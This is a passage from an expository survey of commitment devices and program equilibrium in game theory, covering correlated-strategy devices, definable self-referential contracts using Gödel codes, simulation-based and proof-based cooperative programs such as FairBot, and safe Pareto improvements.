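The conditions for voluntary commitment also imply the other half of the folk theorem, that no equilibrium gives player $i$ less than the minmax payoff $v_i$. Private play means that the opponent's devices respond identically to all of the player's neutral devices, so the opponent is in effect using one fixed mixed strategy against them. Unconditioned play lets the player choose the neutral device that is the best reply to that strategy, which yields at least $v_i$. Without private play, a player could get less than $v_i$. In the game with two fighting styles, a copier whose device could distinguish the trend setter's neutral devices would match his style every time and limit his payoff to 1.

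Devices can reach more payoffs than programs, even though devices produce only single actions and programs can produce mixed strategies, because players can choose their devices at random. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency*, a 2007 version of the paper, points out that Tennenholtz's players could also randomise over programs, but that programs with deterministic output would then be enough. It later adds that tossing a coin in private before choosing a device may be easier in practice than building a device that randomises.

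Like Tennenholtz's theorem, this one places no condition on how the punishment affects the punisher's payoff. In both fighting games, fighting a deviator is in the punisher's interest. In other games, a player may regret the fallback action, and only a model in which contracts lapse after a disagreement rules that out.

### Finite forms, more players and sealed numbers

The construction uses infinitely many devices because the proposals and the numbers can take any value. A finite version works for correlated strategies whose probabilities are multiples of $1/n$, with the players drawing their numbers from $1/n, 2/n,\dots,1$. With whole percentages ($n=100$) and a default game of four cells, there are 176,851 possible proposals and about 35 million forms per player. This many forms is manageable in practice because each form is short and the time to compute the outcome grows only with the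 number of digits in $n$.

An exact version with finitely many devices is almost never possible. For games with rational payoffs, Kalai and colleagues show that it exists only if the feasible, individually rational payoffs form a rectangle with sides parallel to the axes. In the fight-or-relinquish triangle, for example, payoffs on the long side add up to 10, the highest total in the game, so an equilibrium there can only use pairs of devices whose payoffs also add up to 10. Among those devices, one player's gain is the other's loss, and such a game has a single equilibrium payoff. A finite device space contains only finitely many of these subgames, so its equilibria reach only finitely many points on that side. The region for the prisoner's dilemma isn't a rectangle either.

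The same technique works with more than two players. It allows stronger punishments than Tennenholtz's programs do, because the punishers can run a jointly controlled lottery among themselves instead of mixing independently. Suppose a smuggler picks one of two gates, two guards each pick a gate to watch, and it takes both guards to stop her. If the guards choose independently, the best they can do is pick each gate half the time, which stops her a quarter of the time, but if they follow the same coin toss, they stop her half the time. The 2007 version leaves the modeller to choose whether every device is visible to all the others or a group can have devices visible only to its own members' devices.

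Ordinary contracts can also include jointly controlled lotteries. Kalai and colleagues consider two people who each have a claim to something indivisible, such as custody of a child.

| | Second insists | Second yields |
|---|---|---|
| **First insists** | 0, 0 | 3, 2 |
| **First yields** | 2, 3 | 0, 0 |

If each independently insists with the same probability $p$, each gets $5p(1-p)$ on average, which is at most 1¼. Each can instead submit a signed contract and a sealed envelope containing the number 1 or 2, which removes the need for a mediator to toss a coin. Under the contract, the first person insists and the second yields if the numbers match, and they do the reverse if the numbers differ. A player who picks 1 or 2 with equal probability makes a match as likely as a mismatch, whatever the other does, and so guarantees each an average of 2.5. This is the finite construction with $n=2$.

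Cryptography can replace the envelopes. Each player openly submits a large number that is the product of either two or three primes, and the contract depends on whether the players' numbers have the same number of prime factors. After submitting a number, a player can't change how many factors it has. The method relies on the assumption that nobody else can practically count the factors until the player reveals them.

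### Too many equilibria

A theorem that makes every individually rational payoff an equilibrium payoff predicts very little. In fight-or-relinquish, (5, 5), (8, 2) and (2, 2) are all equilibrium payoffs, and nothing in the model favours one over another. The players also have to settle on exactly the same proposal. If one writes 50% and the other 50.1%, both end up fighting. According to the 2007 version, its construction takes a lot of coordination to achieve anything better than minmax play.

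Players can fail to agree in equilibrium. Suppose the first player proposes the correlated strategy worth (8, 2), the second proposes the one worth (2, 8), and both name fighting as their fallback. They fight and get 2 each. A player who accepted the other's proposal instead would still get 2, so neither gains by accepting.

Kalai and colleagues reply that people usually talk first. They imagine a real estate office with a large stock of contracts, where a sale goes through only if the buyer and the seller sign the same one. Without communication, the two would hardly ever pick the same contract. If they can talk, even without binding themselves by what they say, they are fairly likely to coordinate, as buyers and sellers do every day. Standard contracts combined with cheap talk would then be a natural commitment device. In the 2007 version, they also suggest a default correlated strategy,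 such as the individually rational one with the highest total payoff, which players could accept by submitting a single number. But whoever sets this default has to know the payoffs, whereas an outsider who knows only the available actions can set up the original device space.

The reply works best when both sides mainly want a deal, and is weaker when each has a reason to hold out for a better one. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, describe two countries that dispute a newly ice-free seaway. Each can back its claim with a navy or with only an announcement. If one sends its navy and the other makes an announcement, the first gets 5 and the second gets 0. If both send navies, each loses 10. If each country expects the other to back down, each expects about 5 and will reject any deal that offers less. Their combined payoff is never more than 7, so no deal can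 satisfy both. A less confident country also has a reason to feign confidence in the talks.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, direct this objection at folk theorems in general, including this one. Players can reach any efficient payoff, but to agree on a particular one they may first have to agree on what would have happened without it. Sauerberg and Oesterheld address this with a safe Pareto improvement, a change that leaves nobody worse off however the players would have behaved. They illustrate it with a game of Chicken in which each player can dare or swerve, and the second player can also concede. Conceding gives the first player 8 and the second 0. The second player always does better by swerving than by conceding, so she never concedes in the default game.

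Before playing, the two agree to write "dare" or "swerve" on pieces of paper and to carry out a prearranged outcome for each combination:

| What they write | Payoffs in the default game | Payoffs under the agreement | What they actually do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | Hold a lottery between both daring and both swerving |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | Second concedes, first pays 3 |
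| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | Second concedes, first pays 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | Second concedes, first pays 4 |

The agreement moves every payoff halfway towards 5, so the new game has the same strategic structure as the old one. If the players write down whatever they would have done in the default game, neither can lose, and they needn't agree on what that would have been. The argument's weak point is its assumption that people play two games with the same structure in the same way. Both players must also sign the agreement before they start.

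### Programs that renegotiate

In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) try to get a similar protection from programs that each player chooses alone. In their example, two AI assistants have to schedule a meeting for their principals. The payoffs are (3, 1) if both assistants pick slot 1, (1, 3) if both pick slot 2, and (1, 1) if both pick slot 3. If they pick different slots, there is no meeting and both get 0.

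The players can still fail to meet here even if their programs can read each other. Suppose each player thinks the other has probably submitted a program that picks its owner's favourite slot unless the opposing program always picks the other slot. The best reply is a program that always picks one's own favourite. If both players reason like this, one program always picks slot 1, the other always picks slot 2, and the players don't meet. This isn't a Nash equilibrium, because both players are wrong about the other's program. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore assume only that each player does what is best given their own beliefs, which may be mistaken.

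Their remedy is to wrap the original program, which they call the default program, in a second layer:

```
if the other program does not renegotiate:
    run my default program against it
else:
    work out what the two default programs would do
    if we both propose the same improvement on that outcome:
        play my part of the improvement
    else:
        play my part of the original outcome
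```

In the scheduling example, both programs could propose to replace any clash with slot 3. The players would still demand their favourite slots first. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that a player loses nothing by adding this renegotiation step, provided that opponents don't treat a program worse just for being willing to renegotiate.

But the two players might propose different improvements, and then they face the original problem again, now over which improvement to choose. So each program instead announces a set of outcomes it would accept, and this set may depend on how the other program chooses its own. If the sets overlap, a fixed rule picks an efficient outcome from the overlap. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions about beliefs, players who accept more outcomes whenever doing so doesn't lower their payoff will each get at least a floor. A player's floor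 is their lowest payoff in any efficient outcome, which amounts to what they would get by giving in completely. In the scheduling game the floor is 1 each, the payoff from slot 3.

The floor is set there because a more generous fallback would reward an opponent for causing a clash. With this floor, the player offers the opponent no more than they would have got by giving in.

This guarantee helps players only when a clash would be worse for them than giving in completely. In the custody game, the efficient outcomes give each player between 2 and 3, so each is guaranteed at least 2. That is much better than the 0 they get if both insist, though less than the 2.5 from the sealed numbers. In fight-or-relinquish, a player who gives in completely gets 0, which is less than the 2 from fighting, so the guarantee adds nothing.

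DiGiovanni and colleagues show that players may end up barely above the floor, even if they renegotiate many times and must improve the outcome in every round. This happens if each player expects the other to concede almost everything by the last round, because both then offer only tiny concessions along the way.

The belief assumptions have turned out to be a weakness. In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (April 2026), DiGiovanni writes that the second algorithm, which uses sets of acceptable outcomes, should be reworked. It offers the fallback to any opponent that uses the same kind of program, however hard that opponent bargains. An opponent who might have compromised then has little to lose by holding out for everything. The proposed fix is to offer the fallback only to opponents who don't bargain harder because of it, but DiGiovanni has yet to confirm formally that this works.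 The results also assume that the players commit simultaneously and can verify exactly how each other's programs would have responded to different opponents.

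## Contracts written in a formal language

In the device space of Kalai and colleagues, two matching proposals take effect because the designer made that a rule, so one could object that the designer built the cooperation in. *Definable and Contractible Contracts* (Peters and Szentes, 2012) instead lets players submit any contract they can write in the language of arithmetic. This general-purpose language already contains the contracts that cooperation needs.

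### Reciprocal tax exemptions

Pennsylvania exempts people who work there but live in another state from its state tax, provided that their home state has a "reciprocal" agreement. Peters and Szentes (2009), in an earlier version of the paper, ask what the word "reciprocal" can mean in such a law. Suppose states A and B face a prisoner's dilemma in which exempting the other's residents counts as cooperating and taxing them as defecting. Since unconditional promises achieve nothing in that game, each state's law has to depend on the other's, which seems to require a definition like this:

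> A reciprocal law exempts the residents of any state that has a reciprocal law, and taxes everyone else.

The definition uses the word it is supposed to define. A modeller could avoid this by listing all the laws that set a fixed tax rate, adding one more law called $r$, and declaring that two states with $r$ exempt each other. Both states choosing $r$ is then an equilibrium.

Peters and Szentes object that the modeller has chosen the list to get the desired outcome. The list also leaves out laws that seem just as reciprocal, such as one that exempts any state that exempts any state that exempts any state, and so on forever. $r$ works for only one kind of deal, so if A is to grant a full exemption and B a partial one, the modeller has to add two more special laws.

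Ending the chain of conditions after a finite number of steps doesn't help. Suppose A exempts the residents of any state that unconditionally exempts A's residents, and B exempts A's residents unconditionally. Then A would do better to repeal its law and tax B's residents, since B will exempt A's residents anyway.

### Turning texts into numbers

The logician Kurt Gödel found a way to give every text its own number, now called its Gödel code. First give each symbol a number, say 1 for "x", 2 for "<" and 3 for "4". Then take the prime numbers in order and raise each to the power of the corresponding symbol's number. The text "x<4" gets the code

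$$2^1\times 3^2\times 5^3=2250.$$

Since 2,250 has only one prime factorisation, anyone can recover the text from the number. A claim about texts therefore becomes a claim about whole numbers, which the language of arithmetic can express.

A contract in this model is a function from the code of the other player's contract to an action. It has to be definable, which means that some formula of arithmetic is true of a code $x$ and an action $y$ exactly when the contract assigns $y$ to $x$. For example, let 0 stand for cooperating and 1 for defecting. The formula

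$$(y=0 \text{ or } y=1)\ \text{ and there is a number } z \text{ with } 2z=x+y$$

defines a contract that cooperates if the other contract's code is even and defects if it is odd. Nobody would want this contract, but it is never ambiguous. Every text has a code, even if the text is nonsense, so a definable contract that names one action per code settles its owner's action whatever the other player submits. A player can also write the coding rule into the contract itself. A judge who has never heard of Gödel can then apply it, and the players don't have to agree on a coding in advance.

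### A contract that recognises its own copies

The obvious way to write a reciprocal contract is to take the sentence "Cooperate if the other contract's code is $x$, and otherwise defect" and replace $x$ with the finished contract's own code. This requires a number that equals the code of the text containing it, even though that code depends on the number chosen.

With the prime coding, the text's code is always larger than the number in the blank, so the two are never equal. Each extra digit makes the number about ten times larger, but it also makes the text one symbol longer. The extra symbol brings another prime into the code, and all the primes after the first four are larger than 10. Peters and Szentes note that the equation setting the code equal to the number has no solution in general.

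Their solution is to have the contract describe how to calculate its own code instead of stating it. They start from a different text with a blank:

> Cooperate if the other contract's code is the code of the text you get by writing the number $x$ into the blanks of text number $x$. Otherwise defect.

In symbols, let $[T]$ be the code of a text $T$, let $\langle x\rangle$ be the text whose code is $x$, and let $\langle x\rangle(x)$ be that text with the number $x$ written into its blanks. The text above is then

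$$c_x(n)=\begin{cases}C & \text{if } n=[\langle x\rangle(x)],\\ D & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

This is not yet a contract, because it still has blanks, but it already has a code. Suppose that code is 812 (a real one would be enormous). The players write 812 into the blanks, which produces a finished contract with a new code, say 5,903. Anyone carrying out the contract goes through these steps:

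1. Look up text number 812, which is the text with blanks.
2. Write 812 into its blanks, which gives the finished contract.
3. Calculate the code of the result, which is 5,903.
4. Cooperate if the other player's contract has code 5,903, and otherwise defect.

The contract thus compares the other contract's code with its own, although the number 5,903 does not appear in its text. J. V. Howard's BASIC program used a quoted copy of its instructions for the same purpose.

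Any other text has a different code and triggers defection. Two copies of this contract therefore form a cooperative equilibrium, as two copies of the matching program do. For the two states, this finite text replaces the endless chain, because each law exempts exactly the state whose law imposes the same condition.

### Agreements in which the players do different things

If A is to grant a full exemption and B a partial one, the two laws have to name each other. A's text would then have to describe B's, which would have to describe A's. Peters and Szentes call such contracts cross-referential, and write them by using two blanks:

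| | Text with blanks |
|---|---|
| **State A** | Exempt fully if the other law's code is that of text number $y$ with $x$ and $y$ filled in. Otherwise tax. |
| **State B** | Exempt partially if the other law's code is that of text number $x$ with $x$ and $y$ filled in. Otherwise tax. |

Let $a$ and $b$ be the codes of these two texts, and fill blank $x$ with $a$ and blank $y$ with $b$ in both. A's law then refers to the text with code $b$ after both its blanks are filled, which is B's finished law, and B's law refers to A's in the same way. With more players, each text has one blank per player.

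Peters and Szentes call the language universal because the same set of contracts serves for every game, whatever the actions are and whether or not the players have private information. They also argue that any sensible model of contracts about contracts should fit inside theirs. This matters most for negative results, because an outcome that is out of reach with a hand-made list of contracts may be reachable with one the modeller left out.

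### Contracts that no computer can carry out

Celik and Peters observe in *Reciprocal Relationships and Mechanism Design* that several related models avoid infinite regress by restricting the contracts players may use. Tennenholtz, for instance, allowed only programs that are sure to stop. Peters and Szentes consider such restrictions arbitrary and enlarge the set of contracts to include definable ones, which always have an answer even when no program can compute it.

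Fortnow (2008) points out in *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* that the players can use functions that a computer could calculate only if it were told which programs eventually stop, and even harder functions. For example, a contract can cooperate if the other player's text, read as a program, eventually stops. The language can express this condition as "there is a number of steps after which the program stops", but Alan Turing proved that no program can check it in every case. A court could therefore face a contract that definitely requires one action and be unable to find out which.

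For this reason, *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) classes the players in this model as non-computable. That is true of the language as a whole, but Peters and Szentes note that a computer can carry out all the contracts they use to support agreements under complete information. Those results therefore still hold if contracts must be computable.

Peters and Szentes mention another advantage of the larger language in the 2009 version. A contract that compares codes rejects a copy with one extra space, just as the matching program does. A definable contract could instead accept any contract that describes the same function as a given one, however it is worded.

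This claim is too strong if it covers every contract in the language. For any statement of arithmetic, there is a contract that behaves like the given one if the statement is true and does the opposite if it is false. A test for identical behaviour would therefore determine the truth of every statement of arithmetic, and Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic can do this. The language can still express narrower tests, such as whether a contract is provably equivalent to the given one.

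### The folk theorem under complete information

In the full model, a contract may name a set of actions instead of a single one. The players submit their contracts, see which actions remain open, and then choose simultaneously from those. The contracts enforce the limits, but within them each player chooses in its own interest. In the game between North and East, East can therefore still bind itself to fight, but if its contract allows it to give way, it will.

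The basic theorem covers players who never randomise. It says that a combination of actions $a^*$ is the outcome of a subgame-perfect equilibrium exactly when every player $i$ gets at least the minmax payoff in single actions:

$$u_i(a^*)\ \ge\ \min_{a_{-i}}\max_{a_i}u_i(a_i,a_{-i}).$$

The players support $a^*$ by submitting cross-referential contracts that punish a lone deviator with the minmax action, much as Tennenholtz's common text does. No equilibrium gives a player less than this minmax payoff, because any player can submit a contract that leaves all their actions open and then play the best reply to what the others do.

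Without randomisation, the theorem can be of little use. In the game with two fighting styles, a trend setter who knows the copier's style can always get 3, and so can a copier who knows the trend setter's. No outcome gives both players 3, so the theorem supports none of them.

If the players can randomise when they choose their final actions, the copier can leave both styles open in her contract and use each half the time, which limits the trend setter to a payoff of 2. A player can therefore sometimes punish more severely by leaving more open in her contract. If the players can also randomise over contracts, the construction of Kalai and colleagues carries over, because its forms are definable whenever the probabilities are rational. The players can then reach correlated strategies such as the even split worth (5, 5), and the result extends to more than two players.

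### Why a punishment cannot depend on the deviation

Szentes (2015), in *Contractible Contracts in Common Agency Problems*, gives a short proof that letting contracts condition on each other does not allow harsher threats. For example, the copier's contract cannot match the trend setter's style every time. If it could, it would hold him to 1 instead of 2.

In this example, the trend setter can reply with a contract that means "find the style that the copier's contract chooses against this contract, and play the other one". As before, he can make the contract refer to itself by including a description of how to calculate its own code. The copier's contract must choose a definite style against that code, so the trend setter always plays the other style and gets 3. Therefore, no contract in the language can match every opponent.

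The general argument has the same form. Let $c_2$ be player 2's contract, and call whatever a player's contract leaves open that player's commitment. Suppose that for each response $d$ that $c_2$ might give, there were some commitment $f(d)$ that player 1 could never combine with $d$. Player 1 could then write a contract $c$ that makes the commitment

$$f\bigl(c_2([c])\bigr)$$

when it meets $c_2$. Player 2's response would be $d=c_2([c])$ and player 1's commitment would be $f(d)$, which is a combination that was supposed to be impossible. There must therefore be at least one response that player 1 can combine with any commitment he likes.

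A deviator can always trigger this response and choose any action against it. So, to work out which outcomes are possible, we can assume that the punishment depends only on who deviated, not on what they submitted instead. Peters and Szentes use this result to prove that some outcomes cannot be achieved when players have private information.

### Private information

Now suppose each player learns their type before submitting a contract. Players of different types can submit different contracts, which lets one player's action depend on the other's type. The uninformed player's contract lists the code she expects from each type and assigns an action to each code.

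A central mechanism designer is an outsider who privately asks each player for their type and then tells the players what to do. Players who take part must follow these instructions. Peters and Szentes give an example in which the designer can do more than contracts can. The first player has two equally likely types and chooses Up or Down. The second has no private information and chooses Left or Right.

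| | Type 1: Left | Type 1: Right | Type 2: Left | Type 2: Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 3, 3 | −1, 4 | 2, −1 | 0, 4 |
| **Down** | 0, 4 | 2, −1 | −1, 4 | 3, 3 |

The designer wants Up and Left for type 1, and Down and Right for type 2, so that both players always get 3. The first player reports truthfully, because lying would give him only 2. If either player refuses to take part, the players can fall back on an equilibrium of the default game in which both randomise evenly. This gives the first player 1 and the second player 2½, so both prefer to take part.

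Contracts can't support this outcome. The second player has to go Left against type 1 and Right against type 2, so the two types must submit different contracts. But then she can deviate to a contract that leaves both her actions open, read the first player's contract to learn his type, and only then choose. Suppose he is type 1 and punishes her by playing Up with probability $\pi$. She gets $3\pi+4(1-\pi)=4-\pi$ from Left and $4\pi-(1-\pi)=5\pi-1$ from Right. The harshest punishment makes the two equal, at $\pi=\tfrac56$, and still leaves her with

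$$4-\tfrac56=\tfrac{19}{6}=3\tfrac16.$$

The calculation for type 2 is the same with the actions swapped. She can therefore always get more than the 3 from the agreement.

The difference comes from what she knows when he punishes her. If she has to choose without knowing his type, he can play Down as type 1 and Up as type 2. Left and Right then each give her 4 or −1 with equal probability, for an average of 1½.

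The general theorem turns this into a pair of conditions. Let $s$ be the outcome function, and let $\tau(t)$ be the set of types that submit the same contract as type $t$. No type may gain by submitting another type's contract and then making the best choice it allows. Nor may anyone gain by submitting a contract that no type was supposed to submit. When only the first player has private information and $p(t)$ is the punishment by type $t$, the condition that keeps the second player from deviating amounts to

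$$E\bigl[u_2(s(t),t)\bigr]\ \ge\ E\Bigl[\max_b E\bigl[u_2(p(t),b,t)\mid\tau(t)\bigr]\Bigr].$$

The maximum is inside the outer average because she chooses her action $b$ after learning $\tau(t)$. With a central designer, the right-hand side would be $\max_b E[u_2(p(t),b,t)]$, since she would have to choose one action for all types. This value is never larger and is often smaller, so the designer's condition is easier to meet.

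The two conditions are the same if all types submit the same contract, but then the second player's action can't depend on the first player's type. The players therefore must trade off how much their actions can depend on types against how much a deviator can learn. Some types may do best to submit the same contract so that it doesn't reveal which of them a player is. According to Szentes, the published article shows that contracts can support exactly what a mechanism with public messages could. Such a mechanism resembles the central designer's, except that everyone sees the reports, and a player who refuses to take part can still respond to them.

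Contracts do as well as the designer if types are independent and no player's payoff depends on another player's type, as in many models of auctions. Suppose a player is equally likely to be strong or weak, and the designer would punish a deviator by having the strong type fight and the weak type yield. A deviator who could read the type from the contract would know whether to expect a fight. If both types instead fight half the time, the deviator faces the same odds as under the designer's plan and gains nothing by learning the type.

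In this proof, the punishers do the randomising themselves after a deviation. The proof uses ordinary Bayesian equilibrium, which only requires each type to do what is best along the expected course of play, so it doesn't require the punishers to want to carry this out.

Other kinds of commitment can match the central designer more generally, as Forges (2013), in *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment*, proves.

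### Firms that share customers

In common agency, several principals (such as firms) deal with the same agents (such as customers), who have private information. Szentes extends the model to this setting by letting each firm's contract depend on the other firms' contracts and the customers' messages.

In his example, two firms with no production costs sell similar goods to one customer, who wants only one of them. She values her favourite at 9 and the other at 8.5, and is equally likely to prefer either firm's good. Prices are whole numbers. If the firms simply set prices, their joint profit is at most 2.

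With cross-referential contracts, each firm charges 9 if the customer reports that she prefers its good and 10 if she doesn't, as long as the other firm has submitted the expected contract. Otherwise it charges 0. The customer has no reason to lie, since lying could only get her a good worth 8.5 for a price of 9. The firms' joint profit is 9, an average of 4.5 each. A firm that deviates has to compete with a free product and earns nothing. The contract has to enforce the price of 0, because the punishing firm would often earn more by charging something.

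The same can happen whenever each customer can deal with only one firm. If the firms are identical, competition makes the outcome efficient when their contracts can't refer to each other, but the firms can reach the outcome a monopolist would choose when their contracts can. Szentes therefore recommends banning contracts that refer to each other in these markets. He acknowledges that they make collusion possible but not certain, because competitive pricing is still an equilibrium.

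## Programs that run or prove things about each other

Two programs that cooperate only when their source code is identical will defect against each other if one has an extra space or a changed comment, as Andrew Critch notes in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld imagines one player writing "if the programs are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect" while the other writes "if the programs are different, defect, otherwise cooperate". Both programs defect because their text differs, even though they follow the same policy. Players who write longer programs independently, perhaps years apart, have little chance of producing the same text.

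A list of acceptable programs helps only with opponents the programmer thought of in advance. A program also cannot always test whether its opponent behaves the same way it does, because no program can decide in every case whether two programs are equivalent, as Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge point out.

Researchers have therefore looked for programs that respond to what the opposing program does, regardless of how it is written. They call the resulting equilibria robust, but Oesterheld says in the interview that robustness is an intuitive notion with no formal definition. The theorems use ordinary Nash equilibrium.

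### Running the opponent

A program could run its opponent and copy the result, but two programs of this kind would run each other forever. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, avoids this by having the program sometimes cooperate without looking:

```
with probability ε:
    cooperate and stop
otherwise:
    run the other program against this one
    play whatever it plays
```

When two copies meet, the first may run the second, which may run the first again, and so on. Each run ends the chain with probability $\varepsilon$, so the chance of more than $n$ runs is $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which shrinks to zero as $n$ grows. The average number of runs is $1/\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the average is ten runs, and the chance of more than a hundred is about 1 in 38,000. The last program in the chain cooperates, and each earlier program copies the move of the one it ran,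 so both players always cooperate and get 3.

Now suppose one player submits "always defect". With probability $\varepsilon$ the other program cooperates without looking, and the defector gets 4. Otherwise it runs the defector, sees the defection and copies it, and the defector gets 1. The defector's expected payoff is

$$4\varepsilon+(1-\varepsilon)=1+3\varepsilon.$$

Defecting yields at most 3 if $\varepsilon\le\tfrac23$, which is the condition for an equilibrium given in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Oesterheld, 2022). With $\varepsilon=0.1$, defecting yields only 1.3.

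Small deviations now reduce the opponent's payoff only slightly. An opponent who cooperates with probability $p$ gets $1+3\varepsilon+(2-3\varepsilon)p$, so with $\varepsilon=0.1$, cooperating 95% of the time yields about 2.9. Against the matching program, the same behaviour would yield 0.05. The opponent can't cooperate in the simulation and then defect in the real game, because its program receives the same input both times and can't tell them apart.

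Oesterheld compares his program to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. The innermost run corresponds to the first round, and each copying of a result corresponds to the next round. He uses this correspondence to turn strategies for other repeated two-player games into programs for games played once.

### Several opponents

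With three players, each program would have to run two others, each of which might run two more. If $h$ is the probability that a run finishes, then $h=\varepsilon+(1-\varepsilon)h^2$. For $\varepsilon$ below ½, $h$ is the smaller solution, $\varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)$, so with $\varepsilon=0.1$ a run finishes one time in nine.

Running one randomly chosen opponent works in some games, but it doesn't always show whom to punish. If player 2's program defects in that run, it may only be reacting to a defection by player 3.

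Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, solve both problems by fixing the depth of the simulation in advance. All programs receive the same sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1. Each program counts the numbers that come before the first one below $\varepsilon$, and the count tells it how many rounds of an imaginary repeated game have already taken place. Suppose $\varepsilon=0.1$ and the sequence begins 0.62, 0.35, 0.04. Two numbers come before 0.04, so each program is in round three and proceeds as follows:

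1. It runs all the programs on the sequence starting at 0.04, which gives everyone's action in round one.
2. It runs them all on the sequence starting at 0.35, which gives their actions in round two.
3. It looks at this history and plays the action that its repeated-game strategy prescribes for round three.

Each simulated program gets a shorter sequence than the program that runs it, so the process always ends. A program can't detect whether anything is missing from the front of its sequence, much as players in a repeated game may not know which round is the last. The number of runs grows so quickly with depth that the expected running time is infinite for small $\varepsilon$, unless the programs reuse stored results.

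Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem for these programs with any number of players. For small enough $\varepsilon$, if a correlated strategy gives every player strictly more than their minmax payoff, some equilibrium yields the same payoffs. The shared numbers keep the programs in the same round and provide common randomness for choosing correlated actions.

### Without a shared source of randomness

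If each program has only its own random numbers, the folk theorem fails. Cooper and colleagues show this with three pirates who have 30 gold pieces to divide. Each can cooperate, defect or hire a lawyer:

- If all three cooperate, each gets 10.
- If anyone defects, the first two defectors in numerical order get 14 each and everyone else gets 0.
- If at least two hire lawyers, everyone gets 9, whatever the third pirate does.

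A single lawyer can't stop a defector. Defecting in return doesn't hurt pirate 1 or pirate 2 either, since each of them is always among the first two defectors. Punishing either one therefore requires both of the other pirates to hire lawyers, so both have to notice the deviation.

Without shared numbers, each pirate's program is in a random round of its own and can notice only deviations that happen in earlier rounds. Let $t$ be the latest round that pirate 1 reaches with probability at least ¾, and suppose pirate 1 defects from that round on. Call the probability of this $a$. Even if pirate 3 always hires a lawyer, pirate 2 does so only with some probability $b$. Pirate 1 gains 4 by defecting when pirate 2 has no lawyer, and loses 1 whenever both lawyers appear. To deter him, the pirates need

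$$4a(1-b)-b\le 0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad b\ \ge\ \frac{4a}{4a+1}\ \ge\ \tfrac34.$$

Pirate 2 must therefore reach round $t+1$ with probability at least ¾. By the same argument with pirate 2 as the defector, pirate 1 must reach round $t+2$ with probability at least ¾. But $t$ was the latest round that pirate 1 reaches with at least that probability, so the pirates can't sustain full cooperation.

This result covers every program that uses its opponents' text only by running it, under a condition that rules out threats to run forever. Tennenholtz's programs can sustain the even split without shared randomness because comparing texts lets both punishers detect a deviation at the same time.

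The difficulty disappears if each player's payoff is a sum of separate amounts, one for each player's action, because the punishers then don't have to act together. In another of the paper's examples, a player gains 5 by defecting, and each of the other two can independently take away 3. If she defects with probability $q$, each notices with probability at least $q(1-\varepsilon)$, so her expected gain is at most $5q-6q(1-\varepsilon)$, which is never positive if $\varepsilon\le\tfrac16$. For games of this kind, Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem without shared randomness, though it covers only payoffs that players can produce by randomizing independently.

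Running an opponent more than once can also help. Suppose one player has $3 and can keep it or send it to a second player, who receives double. The second can return $4 and keep $2, or keep all $6. If the second player's program is greedy with probability $g$ and the first player's program runs it once before deciding, the second player expects

$$(1-g)(2+4g)=2+2g-4g^2,$$

which is more than 2 for small $g$. If the first player's program runs it twice and sends the money only if both runs are fair, the second player expects $(1-g)^2(2+4g)=2-6g^2+4g^3$. That is less than 2 for any positive $g$, so the second player does best to be fair every time. These repeated runs finish because the second player's program can simply return the money without running anything.

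### Looking for a proof

A program can also try to prove what its opponent will do instead of running it. Barász, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, study FairBot, a program that searches for a proof that its opponent cooperates with it, cooperates if it finds one, and defects otherwise. The proofs use Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, which can describe programs using codes like those in Peters and Szentes's contracts. If the axioms prove only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

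When two FairBots meet, a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 rules out mutual defection. The definition of FairBot alone seems to allow either outcome. Both might cooperate because each has found a proof that the other does, or both might defect because there is no proof to find.

Write $\Box\varphi$ for the statement "there is a proof of $\varphi$". Löb's theorem says that if Peano arithmetic proves $\Box\varphi\to\varphi$, meaning "if $\varphi$ is provable, then $\varphi$ is true", then it also proves $\varphi$. Let $A$ be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates and $B$ the statement that the second does. By the definition of the programs,

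$$\Box A\to B\qquad\text{and}\qquad \Box B\to A.$$

A proof that both cooperate would yield a proof of each statement separately. Each program would then find the proof it needs and cooperate. So Peano arithmetic proves

$$\Box(A\text{ and }B)\to(A\text{ and }B),$$

and Löb's theorem gives a proof of "$A$ and $B$". Both programs find proofs and cooperate. LaVictoire and colleagues, in the workshop version of the paper, credit this result to an unpublished 2012 draft by Vladimir Slepnev. The argument nowhere uses the assumption that the two texts are identical, so the programs can be in different programming languages and even, within limits, use different axioms.

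The proof of Löb's theorem relies on a sentence that refers to itself, much like a contract that calculates its own code:

1. Let $\psi$ be a sentence that means "if $\psi$ is provable, then $\varphi$".
2. If $\psi$ has a proof, then Peano arithmetic can also prove that $\psi$ has a proof. Together with $\psi$, this gives a proof of $\varphi$. So if $\psi$ is provable, $\varphi$ is provable.
3. By assumption, if $\varphi$ is provable, then $\varphi$ is true. So if $\psi$ is provable, $\varphi$ is true.
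4. This is exactly what $\psi$ states, so steps 2 and 3 prove $\psi$. Since $\psi$ is provable, $\varphi$ follows.

The same reasoning can lead to defection. Suppose a program cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) shows that two copies of this program defect against each other. The proof is the argument above with cooperation and defection swapped. A designer who relied on intuition would wrongly choose this program over FairBot because it looks more trusting.

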